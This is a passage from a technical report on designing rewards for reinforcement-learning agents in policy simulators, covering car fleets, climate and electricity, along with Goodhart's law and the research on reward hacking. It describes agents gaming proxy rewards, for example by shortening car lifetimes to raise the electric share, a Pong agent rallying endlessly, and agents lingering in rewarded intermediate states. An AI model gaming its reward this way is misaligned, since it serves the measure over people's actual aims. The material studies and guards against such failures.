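Since c can't exceed 0.10, the result is negative at every wholesale price the simulator allows. Each kilowatt-hour that customers use therefore lowers the reward, because the reward counts what people pay for electricity but leaves out what they get from it. An agent would cut electricity use to zero if it could. DR-Gym's limits on how much customers cut their use prevent this, much as a limit on car lifetimes would in the Norway model.

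### Twenty-two climate strategies to choose from

Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, left the choice of weights until after training. Their climate model, JUSTICE, has 12 agents, one for each region of the world. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent decides how much to cut emissions and how much of its region's income to save. All agents receive the same two rewards, global economic output and 1 divided by the global temperature rise.

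The researchers drew 100 pairs of weights, trained the agents on each weighted sum and kept the 22 strategies that no other strategy dominated. From these they picked a climate strategy, an economic strategy and a compromise. For the climate strategy, they chose one slightly warmer than the coolest of the 22 because its output was much higher. The researchers' judgement therefore affects which options policymakers are likely to notice, even when the method produces a set of solutions.

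The compromise did slightly better on both objectives than the single solution of RICE50+, an established model that maximises one welfare function. The comparison is only approximate because the two models calculate temperature differently. Under the compromise, the world still warms by about 3.5 °C by 2300. The compromise also had the lowest average inequality of emissions between regions, although neither reward includes equality. Biswas and colleagues conclude that fair policy design needs explicit equity objectives. They are right, because different weights could easily have produced a less equal result.

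The temperature reward penalises each extra half degree less as the world gets hotter, whereas climate economists usually assume that damage accelerates. Warming from 1 to 1.5 °C lowers the reward by 0.33, but warming from 3 to 3.5 °C lowers it by only 0.05. The other reward partly corrects this, because output falls with climate damage in the model.

Because the training uses weighted sums, it can miss strategies like the halfway path. It also requires many more training runs as the number of objectives grows. If the weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and each needs its own run.

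### Is a single number enough?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning needs several rewards. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote Richard Sutton and Michael Littman's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go further and propose that maximising such a reward could give rise to intelligence and all its abilities. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward given only for winning. They acknowledge that people have several objectives, but argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They prefer this general method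 to special ones for problems with several objectives.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the general case is a list of rewards, since a single reward is a list of length one. They also note that weighted sums can't find every good compromise, as with the halfway path. This is an objection to weighted sums more than to single numbers, because a product is also a single number, as is a formula with a steep penalty above 250,000 stranded households. Such formulas usually apply to totals over the whole run, but the agent can receive the change in the formula's value at each step, as in the AI Economist.

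Another of their objections is that a single number cannot, in general, represent strict priorities such as "strand no one, and only then remove as many petrol cars as possible". In a simulator that counts whole households and a limited number of cars, a huge weight on stranded households has the same effect, but rewards of such different sizes make training difficult, so a hard constraint is usually simpler.

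Their most important point for public policy is that preferences change. An agent trained only on a single combined reward has to learn again when the weights change, but one that receives the rewards separately can prepare for several sets of weights at once. A new government with different priorities could then switch strategies immediately. Silver and colleagues may well be right that one number is enough once everyone has agreed on the weights, but people rarely agree on them in politics.

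### Who chooses the weights

In all four simulators, researchers decided how to combine the aims, but their training does not prepare them to judge how many euros a stranded household is worth. Trott and colleagues write that real use would need input from representative stakeholders. Biswas and colleagues hope that JUSTICE will support climate negotiations, but they have not yet studied how negotiators would use it.

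In participatory modelling, the people affected by a decision help to build the model, choose what it measures and discuss its results. System dynamics has long used workshops for this, partly because people can discuss a diagram of stocks and flows without knowing the equations. The main benefit for a reward may be that participants spot missing aims before anyone discusses weights. A rural bus user, for example, would probably notice at once that a reward for removing petrol cars ignores people who can't get to work.

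Participants can also choose between concrete outcomes, which is easier than naming a weight. Someone who values removing a petrol car at €20,000 and prefers path A to path C has implied that stranding a household is worse than losing €20,000. A few more choices would narrow the range for that value and reveal any contradictions. An agent can learn weights from many such comparisons. But the results depend on who attends, and people may answer differently if the paths are different or described differently.

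Participants will also disagree about the weights, and averaging them can favour a path that is nobody's first choice. Suppose everyone sets the harm to a stranded household at €20,000. Half the group values removing a petrol car at €5,000 and therefore prefers path D, while the other half values it at €30,000 and prefers path C. The average is €17,500, for which path A is best. Path A may be a good compromise because it is everyone's second choice, but the group can only judge that if it sees the paths as well as the average.

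## Why optimising a proxy can make the aim worse

However carefully a group chooses its weights, the reward will probably leave out part of the aim. Sometimes this does little harm, because a higher reward still means a better result. In other cases, training improves the result for a while and then makes it worse. Researchers have tried to work out mathematically when each happens, but a car-fleet model only partly meets their assumptions.

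### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when choosing the plan with the highest score also selects for error in the score. Suppose a plan's score equals its true value plus a random error. A modeller who picks the highest-scoring of a thousand tax plans will tend to pick one that is good but whose error also raised its score. If true values and errors are normally distributed with equal variance, a plan that scores 10 points above average has a true value only 5 points above average, on average. In the fleet, the error could come from households that buy an electric car as a second car. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild, since the chosen plan is still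 better than average.

Larger errors in a proxy can do more damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. A lever that can cut the average car lifetime to one year makes such gaps easy to reach.

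Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for a high score leads to conditions in which the usual relation between the proxy and the aim no longer holds. The relation may always have been more complicated than the modeller thought, with a difference too small to notice in ordinary conditions, or it may change at some point. For example, households might replace petrol cars one for one while electric cars are expensive, and start buying them as second cars once the price falls below €15,000. A modeller who only had data from higher prices would have no warning of the change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate.

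Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy without advancing the aim, even though the two were correlated in past data. Suppose high fuel prices had led people to buy electric cars and give up petrol cars, so the electric-car share rose whenever the number of petrol cars fell. If an agent raises the share with a purchase subsidy instead, fuel prices don't change and people may keep their petrol cars. In the most blatant form, someone changes only the measurement, for example by counting plug-in hybrids as electric.

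Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. If a government pays €2,000 for every scrapped petrol car, people may import wrecks in order to scrap them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in India bred cobras because British officials paid for dead ones. A fleet model with fixed equations can't show this danger, which appears only once a government adopts the strategy.

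### Two programmes with one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that leave out something people value. In the paper's model, the world has several features, more of each is better, and a shared limit forces trade-offs between them. The reward depends on only some of the features.

Suppose a government has €4 billion to spend on subsidising electric cars and buying petrol cars to scrap. Both programmes have diminishing returns, so spending €x billion on subsidies adds 100,000 × √x electric cars, and spending €x billion on scrapping removes the same number of petrol cars. Each electric car added and each petrol car removed count equally towards the aim, but only electric cars count towards the reward. At first, the government spends €1 billion on subsidies and €2 billion on scrapping, and leaves €1 billion unspent.

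| Subsidies (€ billion) | Scrapping (€ billion) | Electric cars added (the reward) | Petrol cars removed | Sum (the aim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100,000 | 141,000 | 241,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 141,000 | 141,000 | 283,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 173,000 | 100,000 | 273,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

The agent first spends the idle billion, which improves both the reward and the aim. After that, it can increase subsidies only by taking money from scrapping. The reward keeps rising, but the sum ends lower than it started.

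Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation of the proxy reward converges, every feature the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted feature a little further, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher. The proof assumes that the reward is continuous and increases with every feature it includes.

They also worked out when the loss has no limit. Any large enough change to the world must be either infeasible or undesirable, and some omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the total value below any given level. In one of their examples, a system recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but reward only two of these. Whichever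 two they reward, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

Spending can't fall below zero, so the loss in the budget example is limited. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that, because of such a floor, optimising a proxy can even improve the aim. If the government had started with only €0.5 billion in each programme, the sum would have risen from 141,000 to 200,000, even though the agent would have abolished the scrapping programme.

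Neth proposes a condition that fits such cases better. Optimising the proxy leaves things worse than today if the proxy omits a feature that is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The example meets this condition when scrapping starts with €2 billion, but not when it starts with €0.5 billion. Like the original theorems, this result is about the long run, so a modeller can't use it to work out how soon the decline begins.

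The proxy is harmless if the omitted features can't change. If parliament reserves €2 billion for scrapping, the agent can spend only the other €2 billion, and it reaches 283,000, the best possible result.

The electric share depends on the numbers of both kinds of car, so the theorem about omitted features does not strictly apply to it, but that makes little difference in this example. With 100,000 electric and 2 million petrol cars at the start, an agent that maximises the final share would spend only about €90 million on scrapping, because removing a petrol car raises the share so little. The sum would be about 228,000, still below its starting level.

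In the SDGym experiment, public money is itself an omitted feature, and only the limits on the levers hold spending down.

### When a proxy can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. It calls two rewards hackable if some strategy scores higher than another on one reward but lower on the other. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and a strategy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward, though it may score the same.

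One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although cleaning two rooms is better.

They proved that over the set of all strategies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every strategy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all strategies the same score. This is because strategies can involve chance. Suppose the aim is to remove petrol cars, and the proxy pays 1 if at least 500,000 of them disappear and 0 otherwise. Three of the example paths and a random mixture then score as follows:

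| Strategy | Petrol cars removed, on average | Proxy reward, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Path C (fewer cars) | 600,000 | 1 |
| Path A (replacement) | 500,000 | 1 |
| Path D (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| C with probability 0.9, D with probability 0.1 | 540,000 | 0.9 |

Among the three pure paths, the proxy never ranks a worse path above a better one, although it gives A and C the same score. The mixture removes more petrol cars than A on average but has a lower proxy score. An agent that moves from the mixture to A therefore earns more reward and leaves 40,000 more petrol cars on the road.

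Considering only strategies that score well, or only those that rarely act at random, doesn't stop a proxy from reversing the true reward's ranking, because both sets still contain small variations in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite list of strategies, such as 20 fixed tax schedules, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward, is not useless and never reverses the true reward's ranking.

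*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the strategies differ along only one line. With just two strategies, for example, a proxy that doesn't rank them correctly must either reverse them or tie them, and a proxy that ties them is useless for choosing between them.

The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists for a list, but a modeller still has to check whether the chosen one is safe. If the aim is fewer petrol cars, the electric share is safe for a list that contains only paths A and D. It is not safe if the list also includes B, because B has a higher electric share than A but more petrol cars.

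Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy ranks even one pair of strategies in the opposite order to the aim, even if the agent never comes near them or they differ by only one car. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition of reward hacking should also separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the aim.

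A similar impossibility applies to the simulator itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if it reverses the real ranking of any two strategies. When all possible strategies are considered, every simulator that doesn't reproduce the real ranking exactly is exploitable, except where all strategies score the same. Even a perfect reward can therefore favour the wrong strategy, and here limiting the choice to a finite list of strategies is not guaranteed to prevent this.

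The paper gives a limit on how large the reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most one percentage point. The simulator could still rate one strategy about 50 points above another when the other is really about 50 points better. The limit is no help for a fleet model with no randomness. If such a model is wrong by one car, it has assigned zero probability to what really happened, which counts as the largest possible error.

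### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why training typically helps at first and then does harm. They describe each strategy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible strategies form a solid with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a strategy scores higher the further its point lies in that direction.

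Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, the true reward rises too. But eventually the point reaches a flat side and has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

In a small example with only one state, the agent chooses each year to subsidise electric cars, scrap petrol cars or do nothing. The proxy reward is 3 for subsidies, 1 for scrapping and 0 for doing nothing. The true reward is 1, 2 and 0 respectively. An untrained agent chooses each option a third of the time.

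| Stage of training | Subsidies | Scrapping | Nothing | Proxy reward per year | True reward per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Point reaches a side | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Up to the second row, the agent mostly replaces idle years with subsidies, which raises both rewards. Once no idle years are left, it can increase the proxy reward only by replacing scrapping with subsidies, and the true reward falls back to its starting level.

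To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small problems, such as walks across a grid or down a tree, and gave each random true and proxy rewards. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs, the true reward fell after its peak. The fall tended to be larger when the proxy's direction was further from the true reward's, and slightly smaller when the agent gave less weight to future rewards. The number of states made no clear difference. These figures do not give the probability of failure in a fleet model, because the rewards were random, whereas people choose indicators deliberately.

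The geometry also suggests when to stop training. The modeller first estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the modeller divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the point has moved, and stops training when this ratio falls below sin θ times its highest possible value in any direction.

In the example, the angle is 71 degrees, so the threshold is about 95 percent of the highest gain. The first stretch reaches 100 percent of that gain, but the slide along the side reaches only 65 percent. The rule therefore stops training at the side, where the true reward is highest along this route.

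In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem. It stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would keep rising. If the true reward in the example had been 2 for subsidies and 1 for scrapping, stopping at the side would have given 1.75 a year instead of 2.

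The rule also depends on the estimate of the angle θ. A modeller who assumed an angle of at most 40 degrees in the original example would get no protection, because training would continue to the end. The rule is most useful when a bad outcome would be much worse than a mediocre one, and when experts can judge enough strategies to estimate θ.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can lead to the worst possible strategy even if it differs only slightly from the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an example that has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state, and large at the goal, say 100. An agent that heads for the goal waits in the common state for a long time, say 100 steps on average. It then spends one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal, and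 returns to the common state. This cycle earns a total reward of 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 in the intermediate state, because people see reaching it as progress. The full cycle earns 101 points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. The agent can earn 1 per step by staying in the intermediate state, so it stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

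Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value, where value means the future reward expected from a state. They proved that in this example, mixing even a small fixed proportion of value into the reward makes the worst strategy optimal, provided the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

The proof covers only this example, but the researchers expect similar failures wherever an agent can only rarely visit the highly rewarded states but can easily stay in a promising state with a low reward. A fleet model fits this description only partly. Charging stations are a means of reducing the number of petrol cars, and an agent rewarded for building them might never stop. But a smaller petrol fleet can last for years, so the agent can keep receiving the benefit without a long wait each time. Potential-based shaping avoids the trap because it gives no reward for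 staying in a promising state.

People's choices can introduce the same error. Marklund and colleagues proved that a common method of learning rewards from comparisons can treat value as if it were reward. For example, a workshop participant may prefer a path with more charging stations only because they expect the stations to lead to fewer petrol cars later. The learned reward could then treat the charging stations as good in themselves.

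### How well the theorems fit a car fleet

The results on hackability, geometry, and means and ends all assume that rewards are assigned to particular states or actions and combined over time. The electric share fits this assumption even though it is a ratio, because its rise from one step to the next is an ordinary reward, and these rises add up.

The ratio does matter when chance is involved. Suppose a strategy leads to path B or path D with equal probability. The average of the two final electric shares is 18.5 percent, but the average fleet has 550,000 electric and 2.05 million petrol cars, an electric share of 21.2 percent. The agent maximises the average of the shares, so a modeller who looks only at the average fleet sees a different number.

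These results also assume a finite number of states and actions, but the stocks and prices in a fleet model vary continuously. Rounding to whole cars and euros would make the model finite, so the impossibility results probably still apply in practice. The stopping rule is harder to apply because it requires the frequency of every action in every state. Karwowski and colleagues warn that estimating these frequencies from simulator runs can take a lot of computation and be imprecise.

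Finally, real training is far less exact than the optimisation in these studies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent eventually gets as close as possible to the highest reward, and Karwowski and colleagues used an algorithm that is given the simulator's transition probabilities. The SDGym agent's short training may have ended long before the share and the number of petrol cars diverged. A reward that looks safe with a weak agent may therefore lead a stronger one away from the aim.

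### A fleet of fixed size

If the aim is fewer petrol cars and the total number of cars is fixed, the electric share is a harmless proxy under all of these accounts. The share then rises in exact proportion to the fall in petrol cars, so the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a constant, whatever the discount factor. Both rewards rank all strategies in the same order, the angle between them is zero, and more training can't make them diverge.

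The size of a real fleet always changes a little, which is enough to make the electric share hackable under the strict definition. But the harm is limited, because the number of petrol cars equals the total fleet multiplied by the non-electric share. The strategy with the highest final electric share can leave more petrol cars than another strategy only if it also ends with a larger fleet, and the percentage excess can't be greater than the percentage difference in fleet size. If the largest fleet any strategy can produce is 2 percent bigger than the smallest, the agent will leave at most 2 percent more petrol cars than the best strategy would.

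The four example paths end with between 1.5 and 3.1 million cars, so the limit is very loose for them. It would allow B, the path with the highest share, to leave about twice as many petrol cars as C, the best path. B actually leaves 50 percent more.

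## Checking a reward before training

A reward is a formula, so a modeller can compute it for any path, even one that no agent has produced. The modeller can therefore find many faults before training.

### Ranking paths by hand

The modeller first writes down a handful of paths that differ in ways people care about. People who know the aim rank them from best to worst, ideally before seeing any rewards. Most people can say that one path is better than another even if they can't say by how much. The modeller then computes each path's total reward, using the discount factor planned for training, and checks whether the rewards put each pair of paths in the same order as the ranking. Knox, in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, calls looking for mismatches of this kind "the most powerful method I'm aware of".

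If the only aim is to remove petrol cars, the four example paths rank C, A, D, B from best to worst, because C removes 600,000, A removes 500,000, D removes none and B adds 100,000. Ranking them by electric share instead gives B, A, C, D.

| Pair | Fewer petrol cars | Higher electric share | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | No |
| A and C | C | A | No |
| A and D | A | A | Yes |
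| B and C | C | B | No |
| B and D | D | B | No |
| C and D | C | C | Yes |

Schumacher and colleagues used Kendall's tau for their traffic rewards. It is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here, the path with the higher reward is the worse one in four of the six pairs, so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

If the reward is minus the number of petrol cars at the end, all six pairs agree and tau is 1, but only because the ranking and the reward use the same number. The test is informative when people rank the paths by everything they care about. Suppose a panel puts A ahead of C because C strands 300,000 households, giving the order A, C, D, B. The petrol count now agrees with the panel on five pairs and disagrees on one, so its tau is 0.67. The electric share agrees on three and disagrees on three, so its tau is 0. The petrol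 count's one disagreement is over A and C, which shows that it leaves out stranded households.

The paths can be imagined instead of taken from the simulator. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) learned rewards from comparisons of imagined paths for three simulators, including a model of pandemic lockdowns. They described each path only by its totals for a few quantities, such as critical cases and the strictness of the rules. Their method needed no more comparisons than methods that used paths from the simulator. They used only pairs of paths that differed in at most two quantities, expecting these to be easier to judge, which seems sensible for a panel too. But a formula or a language model made the comparisons, so nobody yet knows how well people judge paths that could never happen.

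### Eight sanity checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) combines this comparison with seven other checks and applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Example from the car model |
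|---|---|
| 1. The reward pays for a means instead of an outcome | A bonus for charging stations that does not come from a potential |
| 2. The order of paths differs from people's order | B scores higher than A on the electric share |
| 3. The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | A subsidy that might lead to path B |
| 4. A path earns more with an undesirable feature than without it | Cutting car lifetimes from 15 years to one raises the share |
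| 5. An outcome is missing | Public spending, households without a car, diesel cars |
| 6. An outcome counts twice | Rewarding both the share and the petrol count, since both include petrol cars |
| 7. The modeller tuned the reward by trial and error | Changing the formula until one agent's strategy looks good |
| 8. The description is incomplete | The unclear number of steps per run in the SDGym paper |

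For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine driving rewards for which they could calculate this gave the crash a higher total. Such a reward is easy to write by accident. If each step of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that crashes after four steps scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

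The first check also showed that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, which usually helps but is not itself a goal of driving. Only one of the ten publications studied in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run.

The third check takes a little arithmetic. The modeller picks a safe path and a gamble between a good path and a bad one, then finds the chance of success at which both have the same average reward. Suppose a subsidy leads to path A with probability p and otherwise to path B, and doing nothing leads to D. With a reward of €20,000 per petrol car removed minus public cost, A is worth €5 billion, B is worth −€11 billion and D is worth nothing:

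5p − 11 × (1 − p) = 0, so p = 11/16, or about 69 percent

If the reward is the number of petrol cars removed, a subsidy needs only a one in six chance of success for the agent to choose it. The agent would therefore choose a subsidy that fails four times out of five, and people can say whether they would accept those odds. Even the most cautious of the nine driving rewards favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager.

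*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a field as complex as driving. The objection is weaker for a fleet model with nine levers, but it probably applies to a simulator with dozens of interacting governments.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Many people design a reward by training an agent on it, looking at the result, changing the formula and repeating. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 percent of the 24 practitioners surveyed had too. A reward designed this way can end up fitting one algorithm and its settings.

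Booth and colleagues tested this in a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (Kendall's tau of 0.07). They also compared rankings across algorithms, using 107 rewards, and found tau values between −0.08 and 0.25. These figures partly reflect how fast the agents learned, because the measure covered all of training, not just the final strategy.

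Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for the game. For 53 percent of the submitted rewards, the best strategy under the reward was wrong in at least one layout of food and water. Of the 22 people whose rewards they could check for overfitting, 15 had discarded a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, worked clearly better than the one they submitted.

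The rewards were wrong mainly because people rated how good each state looked and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best strategy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable. Ranking whole paths guards against this mistake because it compares total rewards.

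Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A modeller may tune a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, or change the reward because an agent's behaviour reveals something about the aim. Changing the reward only because the current agent learns badly is riskier. A reward tuned on SDGym's agent with its 100 training runs might work poorly with another algorithm or longer training.

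### Pushing the levers to their limits

Handwritten paths contain only what their writers thought of. To find other paths, the modeller can run the simulator with each lever at its lowest and highest setting while the rest stay at their usual values. For SDGym's nine levers, this takes 18 runs plus one for comparison, far fewer than the 100 runs in training. The modeller should record both the reward and quantities that the reward leaves out.

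The table does this for the simple fleet over ten years, with sales fixed at 120,000 cars a year. It uses the electric share of sales in place of the price levers.

| Average car lifetime | Electric share of sales (percent) | Total reward, undiscounted (points) | Cars in use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 25 | 9.1 | 1,954,000 |
| 1 year | 25 | 20.2 | 120,000 |
| 15 years | 90 | 38.3 | 1,954,000 |
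| 1 year | 90 | 85.2 | 120,000 |

The second row shows the one-year lifetime discussed earlier, and the last column would reveal the problem to a modeller who had not foreseen it. The fourth row shows why it is worth testing levers together. On their own, the shorter lifetime adds 11 points and the higher share of sales adds 29, but together they add 76. Testing every combination of limits for nine levers takes 2⁹ = 512 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Runs with fixed settings still miss anything an agent could gain by changing its levers over time, as the agents in the AYS climate model did. A few runs in which a lever switches between its limits at every step would help to find such gains.

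Any surprising run should be added to the panel's ranking. For example, the panel might rank the second row (path E) last. The petrol count ranks E first because E has the fewest petrol cars, so the count gets all four new pairs wrong and its tau falls from 0.67 to 0.

### Measuring the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as a measure for such rankings. It is Kendall's tau with a correction for ties:

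coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which people and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in people's ranking. Suppose a reward pays 1 if at least 500,000 petrol cars disappear and 0 otherwise, and people rank the paths C, A, D, B. A and C then tie under the reward, as do B and D, and people and the reward agree on the other four pairs. The coefficient is 4/√(6 × 4), or about 0.82.

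Calculating the coefficient doesn't require the true reward, and people don't have to compare every pair of paths. In the food-and-water game, coefficients from 12 varied paths had a correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 paths. With 25 paths, the correlation rose to 0.93. A fleet model may need more paths because they can differ in many more ways.

In their user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for that game. They picked the reward that trained better agents in 65 percent of choices without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. However, the ranking of paths came from the game's own score, so the study skipped the step of getting people to agree on a ranking.

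In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final weights hit the landing pad in 63 percent of attempts if the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and in 20 percent if they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average. A method that learned the weights directly from 148 comparisons did about as well, at 70 percent.

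A high coefficient can hide a serious mistake, because every pair counts equally. In an example from the 2025 paper, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 10 percent risk of crashing then averages 4, so it scores higher than staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked, but this is the only mismatch among six pairs, so the coefficient is still 0.67. The list of mismatched pairs is therefore worth reading as well as the coefficient.

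### Distances between rewards

Other measures compare two reward formulas directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, since shaping doesn't change the best strategy. Then it computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of single simulator steps and converts it into a distance:

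distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent on the sample, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how far the best strategy for one reward can fall short of the best possible score on the other, as long as the sample covers the steps that both rewards' best strategies take.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that this guarantee is too weak. Their family of measures, also called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), uses the simulator's rules for what happens next, which EPIC ignores. It treats two rewards as equivalent exactly when they rank all strategies in the same order. A small STARC distance rules out a large loss from optimising the wrong reward, and a large distance means such a loss is possible. Needing the simulator's rules is less of an obstacle in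 a policy simulator than in robotics, because the modellers wrote them.

Both distances need a second reward that represents the aim, and a modeller who has one can often train on it directly. The distances are more useful when the aim is a poor training signal, as emissions were at the simulated crossroads, or when several people have written candidate rewards and want to know which ones really differ.

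They also assume endless runs, which causes trouble with the SDGym reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, it splits into two parts:

new share − old share = (0.99 × new share − old share) + 0.01 × new share

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, so EPIC and STARC discard it. Discarding it is harmless in an endless run, but in a 100-step run the discarded part includes the final share, which is much of what the agent is trying to raise.

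The most serious weakness of every test that relies on sampled paths is that it can miss errors in places those paths rarely reach. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a maze and a reward they called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. On paths from random movement, which rarely reached that spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly, while agents trained on two rewards learned from data, with larger distances of 0.036 and 0.069, did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

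Paths from an expert who went straight to the goal made Mirage look even better, with a distance of 0.00005. Only a mixture of expert and random movement revealed its flaw, with a distance of 0.397, because some of those paths got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. An agent in the fleet model can reset nine levers 100 times in a run, so even a large and varied sample will miss most of the paths the agent could find.

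## Recognising a proxy failure after training

Training can lead an agent to paths that no modeller imagined or sampled, so the finished strategy needs its own tests. An agent with a high reward may have achieved the aim or found a way around it. Until the early 2020s, researchers had mostly collected single examples of such workarounds. In the video game Pong, for instance, one agent kept the ball going back and forth instead of winning the point. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which is still the main experimental study of it.

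### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues used four simulators: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a town in a pandemic, a diabetes patient who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them and judged the agents by a true reward.

A proxy reward can have three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to measure the same concept, such as the share of cars that are electric when the aim is fewer petrol cars. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or period, for example by counting only the cars in Oslo.

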